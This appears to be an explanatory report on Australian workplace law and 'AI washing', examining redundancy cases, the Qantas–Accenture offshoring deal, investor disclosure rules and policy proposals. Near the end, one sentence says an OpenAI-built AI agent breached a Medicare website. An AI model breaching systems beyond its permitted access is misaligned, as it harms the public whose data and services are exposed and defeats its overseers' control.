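The leading explanation of the test is the High Court of Australia's *Helensburgh Coal Pty Ltd v Bartley* (2025). Three of the five judges wrote in a joint judgment that whether the employer still required the job is a question of fact about a decision the employer made. The decision doesn't have to be reasonable. For example, if a company stops needing its payroll clerks because it has bought payroll software, the clerks can't win by proving that the software is bad.

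The explanatory memorandum to the Fair Work Bill 2008, which the Fair Work Commission still uses to interpret section 389, gives examples of operational changes that can make a job redundant. One is that the employer now has "a machine" to do the job, and another is a restructure that divides one employee's tasks among several others. An employer that can rely on an ordinary restructure does not legally have to prove that AI played any part.

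A January 2026 decision about the charity Wesley Mission shows how little automation may matter. *Accountant's dismissal from charity was a genuine redundancy, FWC rules* (Partis, 2026) reports that the charity had lost a government programme worth A$77 million a year and told its support departments to cut costs by 11% a year. One of the people it dismissed, assistant accountant Uyen Phan, estimated that 89% of her duties were still being done.

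The Commission found that Wesley Mission had redistributed, streamlined, automated or stopped needing her duties, and that her job as a whole no longer existed. It also found that the charity made her redundant because of the cost target. Publicly blaming AI would have been AI washing, but the redundancy could still have been genuine.

Employees also struggle when they allege a hidden motive. In the Fair Work Commission's *David Kelly v Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union* (2023), a special projects officer said that the union that employed him had a different "real" reason for making his position redundant. The Commission decided that the redundancy was genuine because the project he worked on wasn't delivering the expected benefits. The union had another position available, but it had reasonable grounds for not giving it to him.

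### If the work continues overseas

The Commission has accepted redundancies even when some of the work went to India. Guidance from the Fair Work Ombudsman, the agency that advises on and enforces workplace law, also lists a business moving overseas among the ordinary causes of redundancy, alongside new technology. Yet section 389, read literally, would seem to rule out most offshoring. A company whose payroll is run from Manila still requires somebody to do that job, and "anyone" ought to include workers there.

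The software developer at the travel company lost on this point too. The travel company's global technology chief testified that an outsourcing company in India had taken over part of her work, other employees had taken over some of it, and her employer had stopped doing the rest. The Commission concluded that the employer no longer required her job "to be performed by anyone".

That case involved a job that was split up, and HRD's *When is there 'genuine redundancy'?* describes the question as whether the whole job still exists, not whether some of its duties do. An employee would have a better argument if one person in India took over exactly the same job. The High Court defined a job by the nature of the work, not its title, which might help that employee. But the judges didn't settle the question, because both sides in *Helensburgh* agreed that the miners' jobs were no longer required.

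An advertisement for the same job overseas can be useful evidence. HRD's *Employee exposes sham redundancy after discovering job advertised overseas* describes an accounts receivable manager at a company serving a private college in Melbourne. In 2024 he found an advertisement in India that matched his job description exactly, including duties he had recently described to his manager. The company blamed a planned cap on international students, but the cap hadn't become law and the college's student numbers were rising.

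The manager won, but only partly because the job had reappeared in India. Neither the company's chief executive nor the manager's boss gave evidence, and the company couldn't show that it no longer needed the job. It also consulted him poorly. One letter, dated 15 July, asked him to comment by 11 July. The Commission awarded him six weeks' pay, A$8,654.88.

Wesley Mission and the college's service company each gave a dismissed worker's duties to colleagues. Wesley Mission won because it had an analysis of the tasks and uncontested evidence from the manager who made the decision. A company that says AI has taken over a job would presumably need similar records, unless it could rely on another operational change.

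An employer that moves work offshore may have to consider redundant staff for jobs abroad. Isoton was recruiting in India through a related business while it cut jobs in Australia. The Commission accepted that Isoton no longer needed the engineer's job in Australia, but found that it should have considered her for one in India. Isoton had assumed she wouldn't want to move there for less money, but she said she would have liked to try it for two or three months.

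This could matter at NAB, which employs its own staff in India and Vietnam, but it matters less at Qantas. Accenture isn't an associated company of the airline, so the Act doesn't require Qantas to find its employees jobs there.

### Helensburgh Coal and the work of contractors

Since the High Court's decision of August 2025, employees can also argue that their employer could have brought contractors' work back in-house. The case concerned Helensburgh Coal, which runs a mine in New South Wales. When the pandemic reduced demand for its coal in 2020, the company cut 90 employees, 47 through forced redundancies, but kept about 60 workers from two contractors. Twenty-two of the former employees said they could have done the contractors' work.

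The company argued that the Commission could consider only the business as it was, with the contractors already in place. The High Court unanimously rejected its appeal. "Redeployment" can include reorganising the workforce, so there doesn't have to be a vacancy. The Commission can ask whether the employer could have changed how it used its workers, but it can't change the nature of the business.

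The facts were unusually favourable to the miners. Much of the contractors' work wasn't specialised, and Helensburgh Coal hired contractors as needed, with no obligation to request any. Justice Edelman also noted that the Commission had found little substantial evidence that using contractors was cheaper. In the Federal Court, Justice Raper had thought an employee could succeed with this argument only in "a rare case indeed".

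A long offshore contract would be harder to overcome. The joint judgment lists contract terms, business choices and practical concerns among the circumstances the Commission can consider, and specifically mentions long-term fixed commitments. An airline that has signed a seven-year contract to send finance work to India could argue that taking the work back would be expensive and disruptive. It could also prove a large difference in wages, which Helensburgh Coal failed to do.

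This gives employers a good reason to be frank about costs in the Commission. Lower wages abroad are a lawful business reason and easy to document, whereas an employer that cited AI would face questions about what the software can do. If a company blamed AI in its press release but relied on labour costs in its legal defence, that would be strong evidence of AI washing, even if the company won.

The ruling allows the 22 miners' unfair dismissal claims to continue, more than five years after they lost their jobs. It doesn't decide whether they should get them back. Most dismissed workers would probably gain more from using the threat of a long case in negotiations than from pursuing one.

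### Decisions about AI itself

At least one employee has won a case over an AI-related redundancy. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) reports that the company "had already decided" to end his employment, which suggests that poor consultation helped him win. Poor consultation would have been a problem whether or not AI could do his job.

Other technology workers have won without any argument about AI. Information Age's *Cybersecurity worker wins $56k over flawed redundancy* (2026) reports that a financial technology company had failed to consult the worker properly. The legal blog Workplace Law describes another 2026 case, in which the Commission found that a redundancy at the logistics company CEVA wasn't genuine because CEVA had also failed to consult properly.

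If the Commission finds that a redundancy wasn't genuine, it must still decide whether the dismissal was "harsh, unjust or unreasonable". At that stage it can consider whether proper consultation would have changed anything. If the employee wins, the main remedy is reinstatement. The Commission can order compensation, of up to 26 weeks' pay, only if it thinks reinstatement is inappropriate.

The Commonwealth Bank's dispute over its voice bot would have directly tested a false claim about AI, but the bank withdrew the cuts first. If the dispute had gone ahead, the union's evidence that calls were rising would have mattered, because a bank that still needs people to answer the phones can't easily prove that it no longer requires their jobs to be done.

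### When the reason itself is unlawful

The Act has separate rules, called general protections, under which the employer's reason decides whether a dismissal or other treatment is lawful. An employer can't dismiss someone or otherwise treat them worse because of characteristics such as age, sex or race, because they belong to a union, or because they use a workplace right, such as making a complaint. Lawyers call dismissal and other worse treatment "adverse action". Saving money isn't by itself a prohibited reason for dismissing people.

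The employee has to identify the prohibited reason and prove the other parts of the claim. Under section 361, the court then presumes that the employer acted for that reason unless the employer proves otherwise. This helps employees because the company usually holds the evidence about a manager's motives. Under section 360, an employer breaks the law even if the prohibited reason was only one of several, though courts require it to have been a substantial one.

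A case against Qantas shows how demanding this is. In November 2020, the airline decided to outsource its ground handling (loading baggage and cleaning aircraft) at ten airports, and about 1,800 people lost their jobs. The Transport Workers' Union argued that Qantas wanted to prevent them from bargaining and striking lawfully in 2021.

Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court accepted that Qantas had commercial reasons for outsourcing during the pandemic. But Qantas had to prove that avoiding industrial action played no part in the decision, and its evidence didn't persuade him. In *Qantas Airways v Transport Workers' Union* (2023), the airline argued that the law didn't protect the workers because they had no right to strike until their agreement expired. The High Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employer also can't act to stop employees from using a right they will have in future.

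Qantas agreed in 2024 to pay the workers A$120 million in compensation. In August 2025 Justice Lee also imposed a penalty of A$90 million, including A$50 million for the union that had brought the case. The outsourcing was unlawful even though he had found, when considering compensation, that Qantas would have outsourced the work lawfully within about a year anyway.

The case doesn't mean that the 2026 Accenture deal is unlawful, since nobody has shown that Qantas had a prohibited reason for it. Proving that AI was an excuse wouldn't be enough to make the deal unlawful either. If the real reason was lower wages in India, Qantas would have misled people about a decision that the law generally allows. But a false explanation could badly hurt an employer in a general protections case. If a company says AI made ten clerks unnecessary, but the software doesn't exist, a judge is less likely to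 believe the company when it denies choosing those clerks because they were union members.

The accounts receivable manager had such a suspicion. He had asked for a pay rise and filed two complaints with the Commission, and the company dismissed him before the meetings scheduled to discuss them. The Commission found "no credible reason for the coincidence", but it decided his case under the unfair dismissal rules.

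### Could a false AI explanation mislead investors?

Australian law could require a company to give the true reason for job cuts, and investors have a more direct right to accurate statements than employees do. Section 1041H of the Corporations Act prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in relation to financial products, which include shares. An investor doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The law treats a prediction as misleading if the company has no reasonable grounds for it, for example a prediction that AI will replace half a department by next year.

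Listed companies must also promptly tell the stock exchange about information likely to affect their share price significantly. This can include a large restructure or its expected savings. The rule doesn't require a company to say how much of the saving comes from AI unless that information is itself likely to affect the price significantly, or the announcement would be misleading without it.

Suppose a company tells investors that AI will save it A$50 million a year, when A$40 million of that will come from lower wages in India. Investors might care about the difference, because savings from software could grow as AI improves, while wages in India may rise. But if the company does save A$50 million, an investor suing for damages would have trouble proving a loss. Mark Ma and colleagues found that share prices barely moved on average when US companies announced AI layoffs, which would make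 a loss even harder to prove.

Vague statements are safer for companies than specific ones because they contain little that a court could find false. An example is a chief executive's statement that AI is changing how organisations work.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, has used laws against misleading statements to pursue greenwashing. In 2024 the Federal Court ordered the fund managers Mercer and Vanguard to pay A$11.3 million and A$12.9 million for misleading claims that investments they sold were sustainable or ethical. ASIC would have a harder case against a company that gave a false reason for cutting jobs, because it would have to connect that reason to the company's shares.

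### What an employee who doubts the explanation can do

The best time to question an AI explanation is during consultation, when the employer may still be able to change its plan. An employee or union can ask which system will do the work, which tasks it already performs, and whether people elsewhere will take over the rest. The company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, but refusing to answer basic questions could support a later argument that it didn't consult properly. If the company and union disagree about what consultation requires, the union can take the dispute to the Commission, whose power to impose a solution depends on the award or agreement and the type of dispute.

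After a dismissal, the employee can argue that the employer still needed the job done, didn't consult or should have offered other work. The Commission can require a company to produce documents, so a claim may reveal task lists, staffing plans or parts of an outsourcing contract that the public would otherwise never see. But an employee can't ask the Commission to cancel a redundancy just because the press release was dishonest, or because keeping the work in Australia would have been better for the country.

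An employee who suspects discrimination or punishment for union activity can bring a general protections claim instead. The time limit after a dismissal is again 21 days, and the employee generally can't pursue both kinds of claim over the same dismissal. The employee may have to choose between them before seeing any of the company's documents. A general protections claim puts the burden of proving the reason on the employer and has no 26-week limit on compensation, but it may go to court, which is slower and more expensive.

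The 20 payroll clerks' best argument would probably be that the company hid the move to Manila during consultation. If the company told them about the move, listened to their suggestions and had no other suitable jobs, they would probably lose, even if it still told newspapers that AI was the reason.

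## What changes do unions, parties, employers and the government propose?

Most of the proposals would give workers more say before an employer introduces AI, or more help afterwards. Few would show whether AI was the real reason for job cuts, and none would directly stop a company from sending work overseas. One might encourage offshoring, because it would raise the cost of replacing workers with software but not with people in India.

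| Proposal | Who makes it | Would it expose a false AI explanation? | Would it restrain offshoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before a decision | ACTU and a House of Representatives committee | Sometimes, to the staff | Only by giving staff time to object |
| Agreements before AI is introduced | ACTU | Partly | Only if job guarantees cover it |
| Six months' extra paid notice for AI dismissals | ASU | No, but it would discourage one | No |
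| A four-day week | ACTU | No | No |
| An AI division at the workplace tribunal | Greens | Possibly | No |
| An AI safety regulator | Government | No | No |

### Consultation before the decision

Under the usual award rule, employers have to consult only after they have made a definite decision. The ACTU wants them to consult earlier, including about the potential use of AI, according to the Minerals Council of Australia's *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025), a briefing note that opposes the idea. In February 2025 the Labor majority on a House of Representatives committee similarly recommended requiring employers to consult on major changes "before, during, and after the introduction of new technology". The Finance Sector Union welcomed the committee's report.

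In February 2026 the ACTU pointed out that many union-negotiated agreements already require employers to consult workers before making a decision. It also told employers that they must all consult as soon as they decide to adopt AI. That overstates the law, because the duty comes from awards and enterprise agreements, which do not apply to every employee.

If the duty had applied earlier, the ASU could have demanded information in August, while Qantas was still negotiating with Accenture. It might have learned how much of the work would go to India before the airline signed anything.

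But a duty that applies only to new technology might not cover the Qantas deal. Qantas could say that it was hiring a contractor and that any AI would come later. By then, the employees with a right to be consulted would have left. Such a duty would be even less likely to cover Coles and Woolworths, which didn't mention AI when they moved office work to Asia. A duty that covered every major change would apply to all three companies.

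In its submission to Parliament's joint select committee on AI, the ASU calls for more transparency about the changes employers anticipate, according to McNamara (2026), in *Worker union criticises 'uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric' AI rollout*. This would be useful at Qantas, where the promised AI is not yet in place. In the union's member survey, 51.3% expected AI to change their role significantly within three years, up from 39.9% in 2025, but only 33.2% reported AI-specific consultation. Union members may be more worried than other workers, and those who expect their jobs to change won't necessarily lose them.

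The ACTU's Melissa Donnelly used NAB as her example when she gave evidence to the same committee. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports her complaint that the bank's managers wouldn't tell the union whether AI was behind the 2,500 job cuts, but that Andrew Irvine then told the media it wasn't. If AI wasn't involved, she asked, "why did he not communicate with workers about it?" A duty to tell workers whether AI was behind job cuts would help to expose companies that hide its role as well as those that exaggerate it.

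### Agreements before AI is introduced

The ACTU's most ambitious proposal, from July 2025, would require employers to reach an "AI Implementation Agreement" with their workforce before introducing new AI. ANMF's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI*, a notice from the nurses' union, says the agreements would include guarantees about job security, retraining, privacy and transparency about how employers use AI. ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* adds that companies without an agreement should lose access to government contracts and research incentives.

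This goes well beyond consultation, because the employer would need the workers' agreement. Whether that amounts to a veto would depend on what happens when the two sides can't agree.

A job guarantee could restrain offshoring, but only if it protected employees from being replaced by other workers as well as by software. An employer that promised only that software wouldn't replace its payroll clerks could still give their work to a contractor in Manila.

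The government can now put some pressure on its suppliers. Australian Industry Group (2026), an employers' association, says a law Parliament passed on 30 June 2026 allows the Commonwealth to favour businesses with enterprise agreements, including "a particular kind" of agreement. In principle, the government could prefer companies whose agreements have strong terms on AI or outsourcing. But it doesn't have to use the power, and when it introduced the bill it was still working out when to do so, according to HRD's *Businesses sound alarm over proposed changes in new labour reforms* (2026). Business critics warned that the preference could corrupt public procurement. Many large companies already have union agreements, so a general preference for such agreements would probably change little.

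### Extra notice and shorter hours

The ASU has also asked for six months' extra paid notice for workers dismissed because of AI, and the ACTU has argued for a four-day week so that workers share in the productivity gains, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A four-day week wouldn't affect the reasons companies give for job cuts, and it wouldn't help people whose jobs had already gone overseas. The extra notice would help dismissed workers more directly, but it would give employers a strong reason not to cite AI when they cut jobs.

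Suppose a Sydney clerk earns A$100,000 a year and costs the employer A$120,000 with overheads, while a worker in India would cost A$40,000. Moving the job would save A$80,000 in the first year. Replacing the clerk with software would save A$120,000 if the software cost nothing, but giving the clerk six months' extra pay would reduce the first-year saving to A$70,000. Automation would save more from the second year onwards, so a patient company would still choose it, but one that needed quick savings might move the job to India.

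The rule would have a larger effect on what companies say. An employer that replaced 100 of these clerks with software could avoid A$5 million in extra pay by calling the change a restructure. Falsely blaming AI would cost a company just as much, so the rule would probably reduce AI washing. But companies that did replace people with AI would also stop admitting it, and their former employees would have to prove it to get the money. Requiring the same notice period for all large redundancies, whatever the cause, would avoid this problem but cost employers more.

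### The Greens' proposals

Greens senator Barbara Pocock, who accused companies of AI washing in November, also blamed AI for the job cuts at Qantas. In a statement that the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper reprinted as *Greens slam Qantas job cuts* (2026), she says Labor is doing nothing to protect workers from "AI-driven job cuts" and accuses big corporations of "hiding behind claims of cost savings". Her two accusations can't both be true of the same job cuts, because AI washing means using AI only as an excuse for cutting costs, while here she says companies use cost savings to hide the effects of AI.

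The statement doesn't name a bill, but it criticises the government for also giving Accenture contracts, including for a Bureau of Meteorology website whose cost it says grew from A$4 million to A$96 million. That complaint is about public spending and doesn't show whether Qantas had a good reason to hire Accenture.

At the 2025 election, the Greens proposed an "AI Workplace Change Division" at the national workplace tribunal. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *AI in workplaces* (2025) costed a commissioner and a team of six at about A$2.1 million a year from July 2026, but the office didn't assess whether that would be enough. Seven people could examine a few large restructures a year. They might expose some false explanations for job cuts if they had the power to demand documents, but the costing doesn't describe their powers.

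The Greens have already changed the law on consultation. When an employer and a union can't agree on a new enterprise agreement, the Fair Work Commission can set its terms. MinterEllison's *Latest industrial reforms* explains that after a ruling in late 2025, the Commission had been using standard terms on some subjects, including consultation, even if the previous agreement was more generous. An amendment moved by Pocock stops the Commission from setting terms that are less favourable to employees than those in the previous agreement.

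The Australian Greens' *Greens win protections for workers in Workplaces Bill* presents the amendment as closing a loophole that employers were using to weaken agreed terms. Without the amendment, a union that had won the right to be consulted before a decision could have lost it after a long dispute. But the amendment doesn't help workers who never had that right.

### The government's plan, forum and review

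The Labor government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. It says that workers' voices and union engagement "must guide decisions on technology adoption", and it promises to make sure that workers' rights are "fit for purpose", but doesn't say which rights would change.

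In March 2026, the Australian Government (2026) responded to the House committee that had recommended earlier consultation. It supported "early, genuine and ongoing consultation" but didn't promise to make early consultation compulsory. It said existing laws applied to AI and that it was studying whether they worked well enough.

That study is the review of workplace law promised in the National AI Plan. Briefings from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it covers the Fair Work Act, safety laws, awards and enterprise agreements. Its list of issues includes transparency, consultation, redundancy and surveillance, but not offshoring. In April 2026 the department was finalising the review and planned to consult unions and employers before publishing it. In May it was still preparing to ask them for examples of gaps in the law. There was no public sign by early December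 that it had published the review.

The secretary of the ACTU and the heads of three major business groups meet at least three times a year in the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, according to HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*. Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister, said the forum would not give unions a veto over AI or provide "a silver bullet solution". She preferred to let unions and employers negotiate over AI in enterprise agreements, though she was "not going to close the door on regulation".

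Parliament set up a separate inquiry by a joint select committee on 20 August 2026, at the opposition Coalition's initiative, according to Hastie, Duniam and Violi's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* says the committee will examine AI's effects on security, productivity and living standards, and whether existing laws are adequate.

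Petitioners on the campaign site GetUp complained that the public had only 16 working days to address 14 terms of reference, and suspected that the two major parties had already decided on the findings. The committee was hearing evidence in the spring, but there was no sign of a final report by early December. If the committee recommends a change to workplace law, both major parties' support for the inquiry could make the change easier to pass.

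### How the government responded to Qantas

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI regulator on the same day Qantas announced its deal with Accenture. When reporters asked about the job cuts, he said AI "represents an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue", Jose and Chen report. A government spokesperson said workers should benefit from new technologies and employers should train them to use AI. Neither reply addressed the fact that most of the work was going to India.

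The planned AI safety regulator wouldn't have dealt with the transfer of a finance department to Accenture either, because its rules are for companies that develop AI and the transfer wasn't a security incident. According to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), the regulator would oversee AI safety, make companies report security incidents and allow independent tests of their models. Albanese announced the regulator after an AI agent made by OpenAI breached an Australian Medicare website.

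The ACTU welcomed the regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* and said the Qantas cuts made it even more necessary. It said Qantas was cutting the jobs "as the company accelerates its use of AI", repeating the airline's explanation two days before Reuters quoted Donnelly's warning that companies might be using AI as a cover.

Donnelly also wants a regulator with power over AI in workplaces, and in September she called for a licensing system in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (2026). Workplace powers could matter more to the Qantas staff, but only if the regulator could also examine job cuts made before the AI is in place.

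The government has other measures that might eventually help workers affected by AI. In July, Albanese announced a national AI framework that would cover the workforce, copyright, education and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). A work safety review released in October proposed protections from AI and surveillance, and unions supported them in the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). Safety rules can stop software from setting impossible workloads, but they generally don't cover whether a company has told the truth about a redundancy.

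Rishworth's view of the labour market may explain why the government hasn't moved faster. In *Australia's labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI* (Rishworth, 2026), the minister cited her department's study as evidence that AI wasn't causing broad disruption. This is a reasonable argument against emergency measures to stop automation, but a poor one against requiring companies to explain job cuts honestly, because they can blame AI for cuts it didn't cause even when it isn't causing broad disruption.

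### The employers' case

Employers object mainly to consultation before a decision. The Minerals Council, which represents mining companies, argues that unions could use it to block new technology. A union that thought the consultation was inadequate could take the employer to the Fair Work Commission, which might decide whether the plan could go ahead. The council adds that the ACTU asked for the same right in a 1984 case, and that the tribunal at the time rejected it as impractical.

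The council is right that some of the ACTU's demands go beyond consultation. The ACTU's 2024 policy would let workers and unions refuse AI in some situations if they decided it wasn't in the public interest. It also classes any AI that affects people's work as "high risk", so a company might have to consult about a program that only sorts its emails. But the House committee's recommendation was limited to major changes, and the council's note often confuses a duty to consult with a veto.

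Delay could be expensive. The government's response to the House committee cites an estimate by the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, that AI will add at least A$116 billion to GDP over a decade, though the estimate is highly uncertain. Employers also have reason to keep a deal secret while negotiating it. If an airline shared its plans with hundreds of employees, the contractor would probably hear about them.

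The unions reply that consultation makes new technology work better. The House committee agreed in its report (Parliament of Australia, *Chapter 5*), finding that consulting workers can prevent employers from introducing AI too fast, designing it badly or wasting money on it. For example, if the Commonwealth Bank had asked its call-centre staff whether calls were falling before deciding to cut 45 jobs because of its voice bot, it could have avoided a dispute, an apology and the reversal of the cuts. Consultation would have been less useful to Qantas if its main aim was to pay lower wages, since its Sydney staff could have done little to help with that.

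Employers can also point to their existing duties. Baker McKenzie calls the duty to look for other jobs for redundant staff "onerous", particularly for large organisations. The government agrees that the law is technology neutral. That is a good reason not to create special penalties for AI, but it doesn't justify leaving companies' explanations unchecked, because a duty to explain every large job cut would also be technology neutral.

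Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4* reports that the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, one of the business groups in the forum, gave a Senate committee on AI a more optimistic view in 2024. It cited an estimate that AI could fully automate only 2.3% of the world's jobs but could improve 13% of them. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the figures are out of date. But if AI mostly helps workers, as the estimate suggests, any company that later blamed AI for large job cuts should have to explain why it needs so many fewer of them.

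### What New York asks employers

Since March 2025, New York State's mass-layoff notice form has asked employers whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoffs. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. By early 2026, no employer had answered yes, according to press reports.

This could mean that AI hadn't caused any of the layoffs. But an employer might also answer no because it expected AI to do the work later, or because AI was one of several reasons and it preferred to list another. Answering yes could bring bad publicity and perhaps, later, extra obligations. The state would have trouble disproving a no answer without examining how the employer did the work before and after the layoffs.

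The answers could still be useful when they conflict with what a company says elsewhere. If a company told investors that AI had made 500 people in New York unnecessary but told the state that automation wasn't a reason, it would have to explain the difference. US employers publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI in 2025, though some of those jobs may have been outside New York or not covered by its notice rules.

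Australia could ask a similar question without creating a new form. Employers who decide to dismiss 15 or more people must already notify the government of their reasons, and the government says it uses these notices to monitor job losses linked to AI. Adding an "AI" box would probably produce the same result as in New York, especially if ticking it entitled workers to six months' extra pay.

It would be better to ask every employer the same questions: who will do the work after the employees leave, in which country, and for which company. If the answer is software, the employer could name the system and say whether it is already in use. Qantas could answer most of these questions, since it has announced that Accenture's staff, mostly in India, will do the work, with AI to follow. A company that really had replaced its clerks with software could also answer them easily. Because every employer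 would be asked, a company couldn't avoid the questions by leaving AI out of its press release.

The government would also have to publish the answers, or at least the totals, since the current notices aren't public. A second notice a year later could show how many people the contractor was using and whether the promised software had arrived. Even then, the system would miss companies that shrink by not filling vacancies or that dismiss people in groups of fewer than 15.
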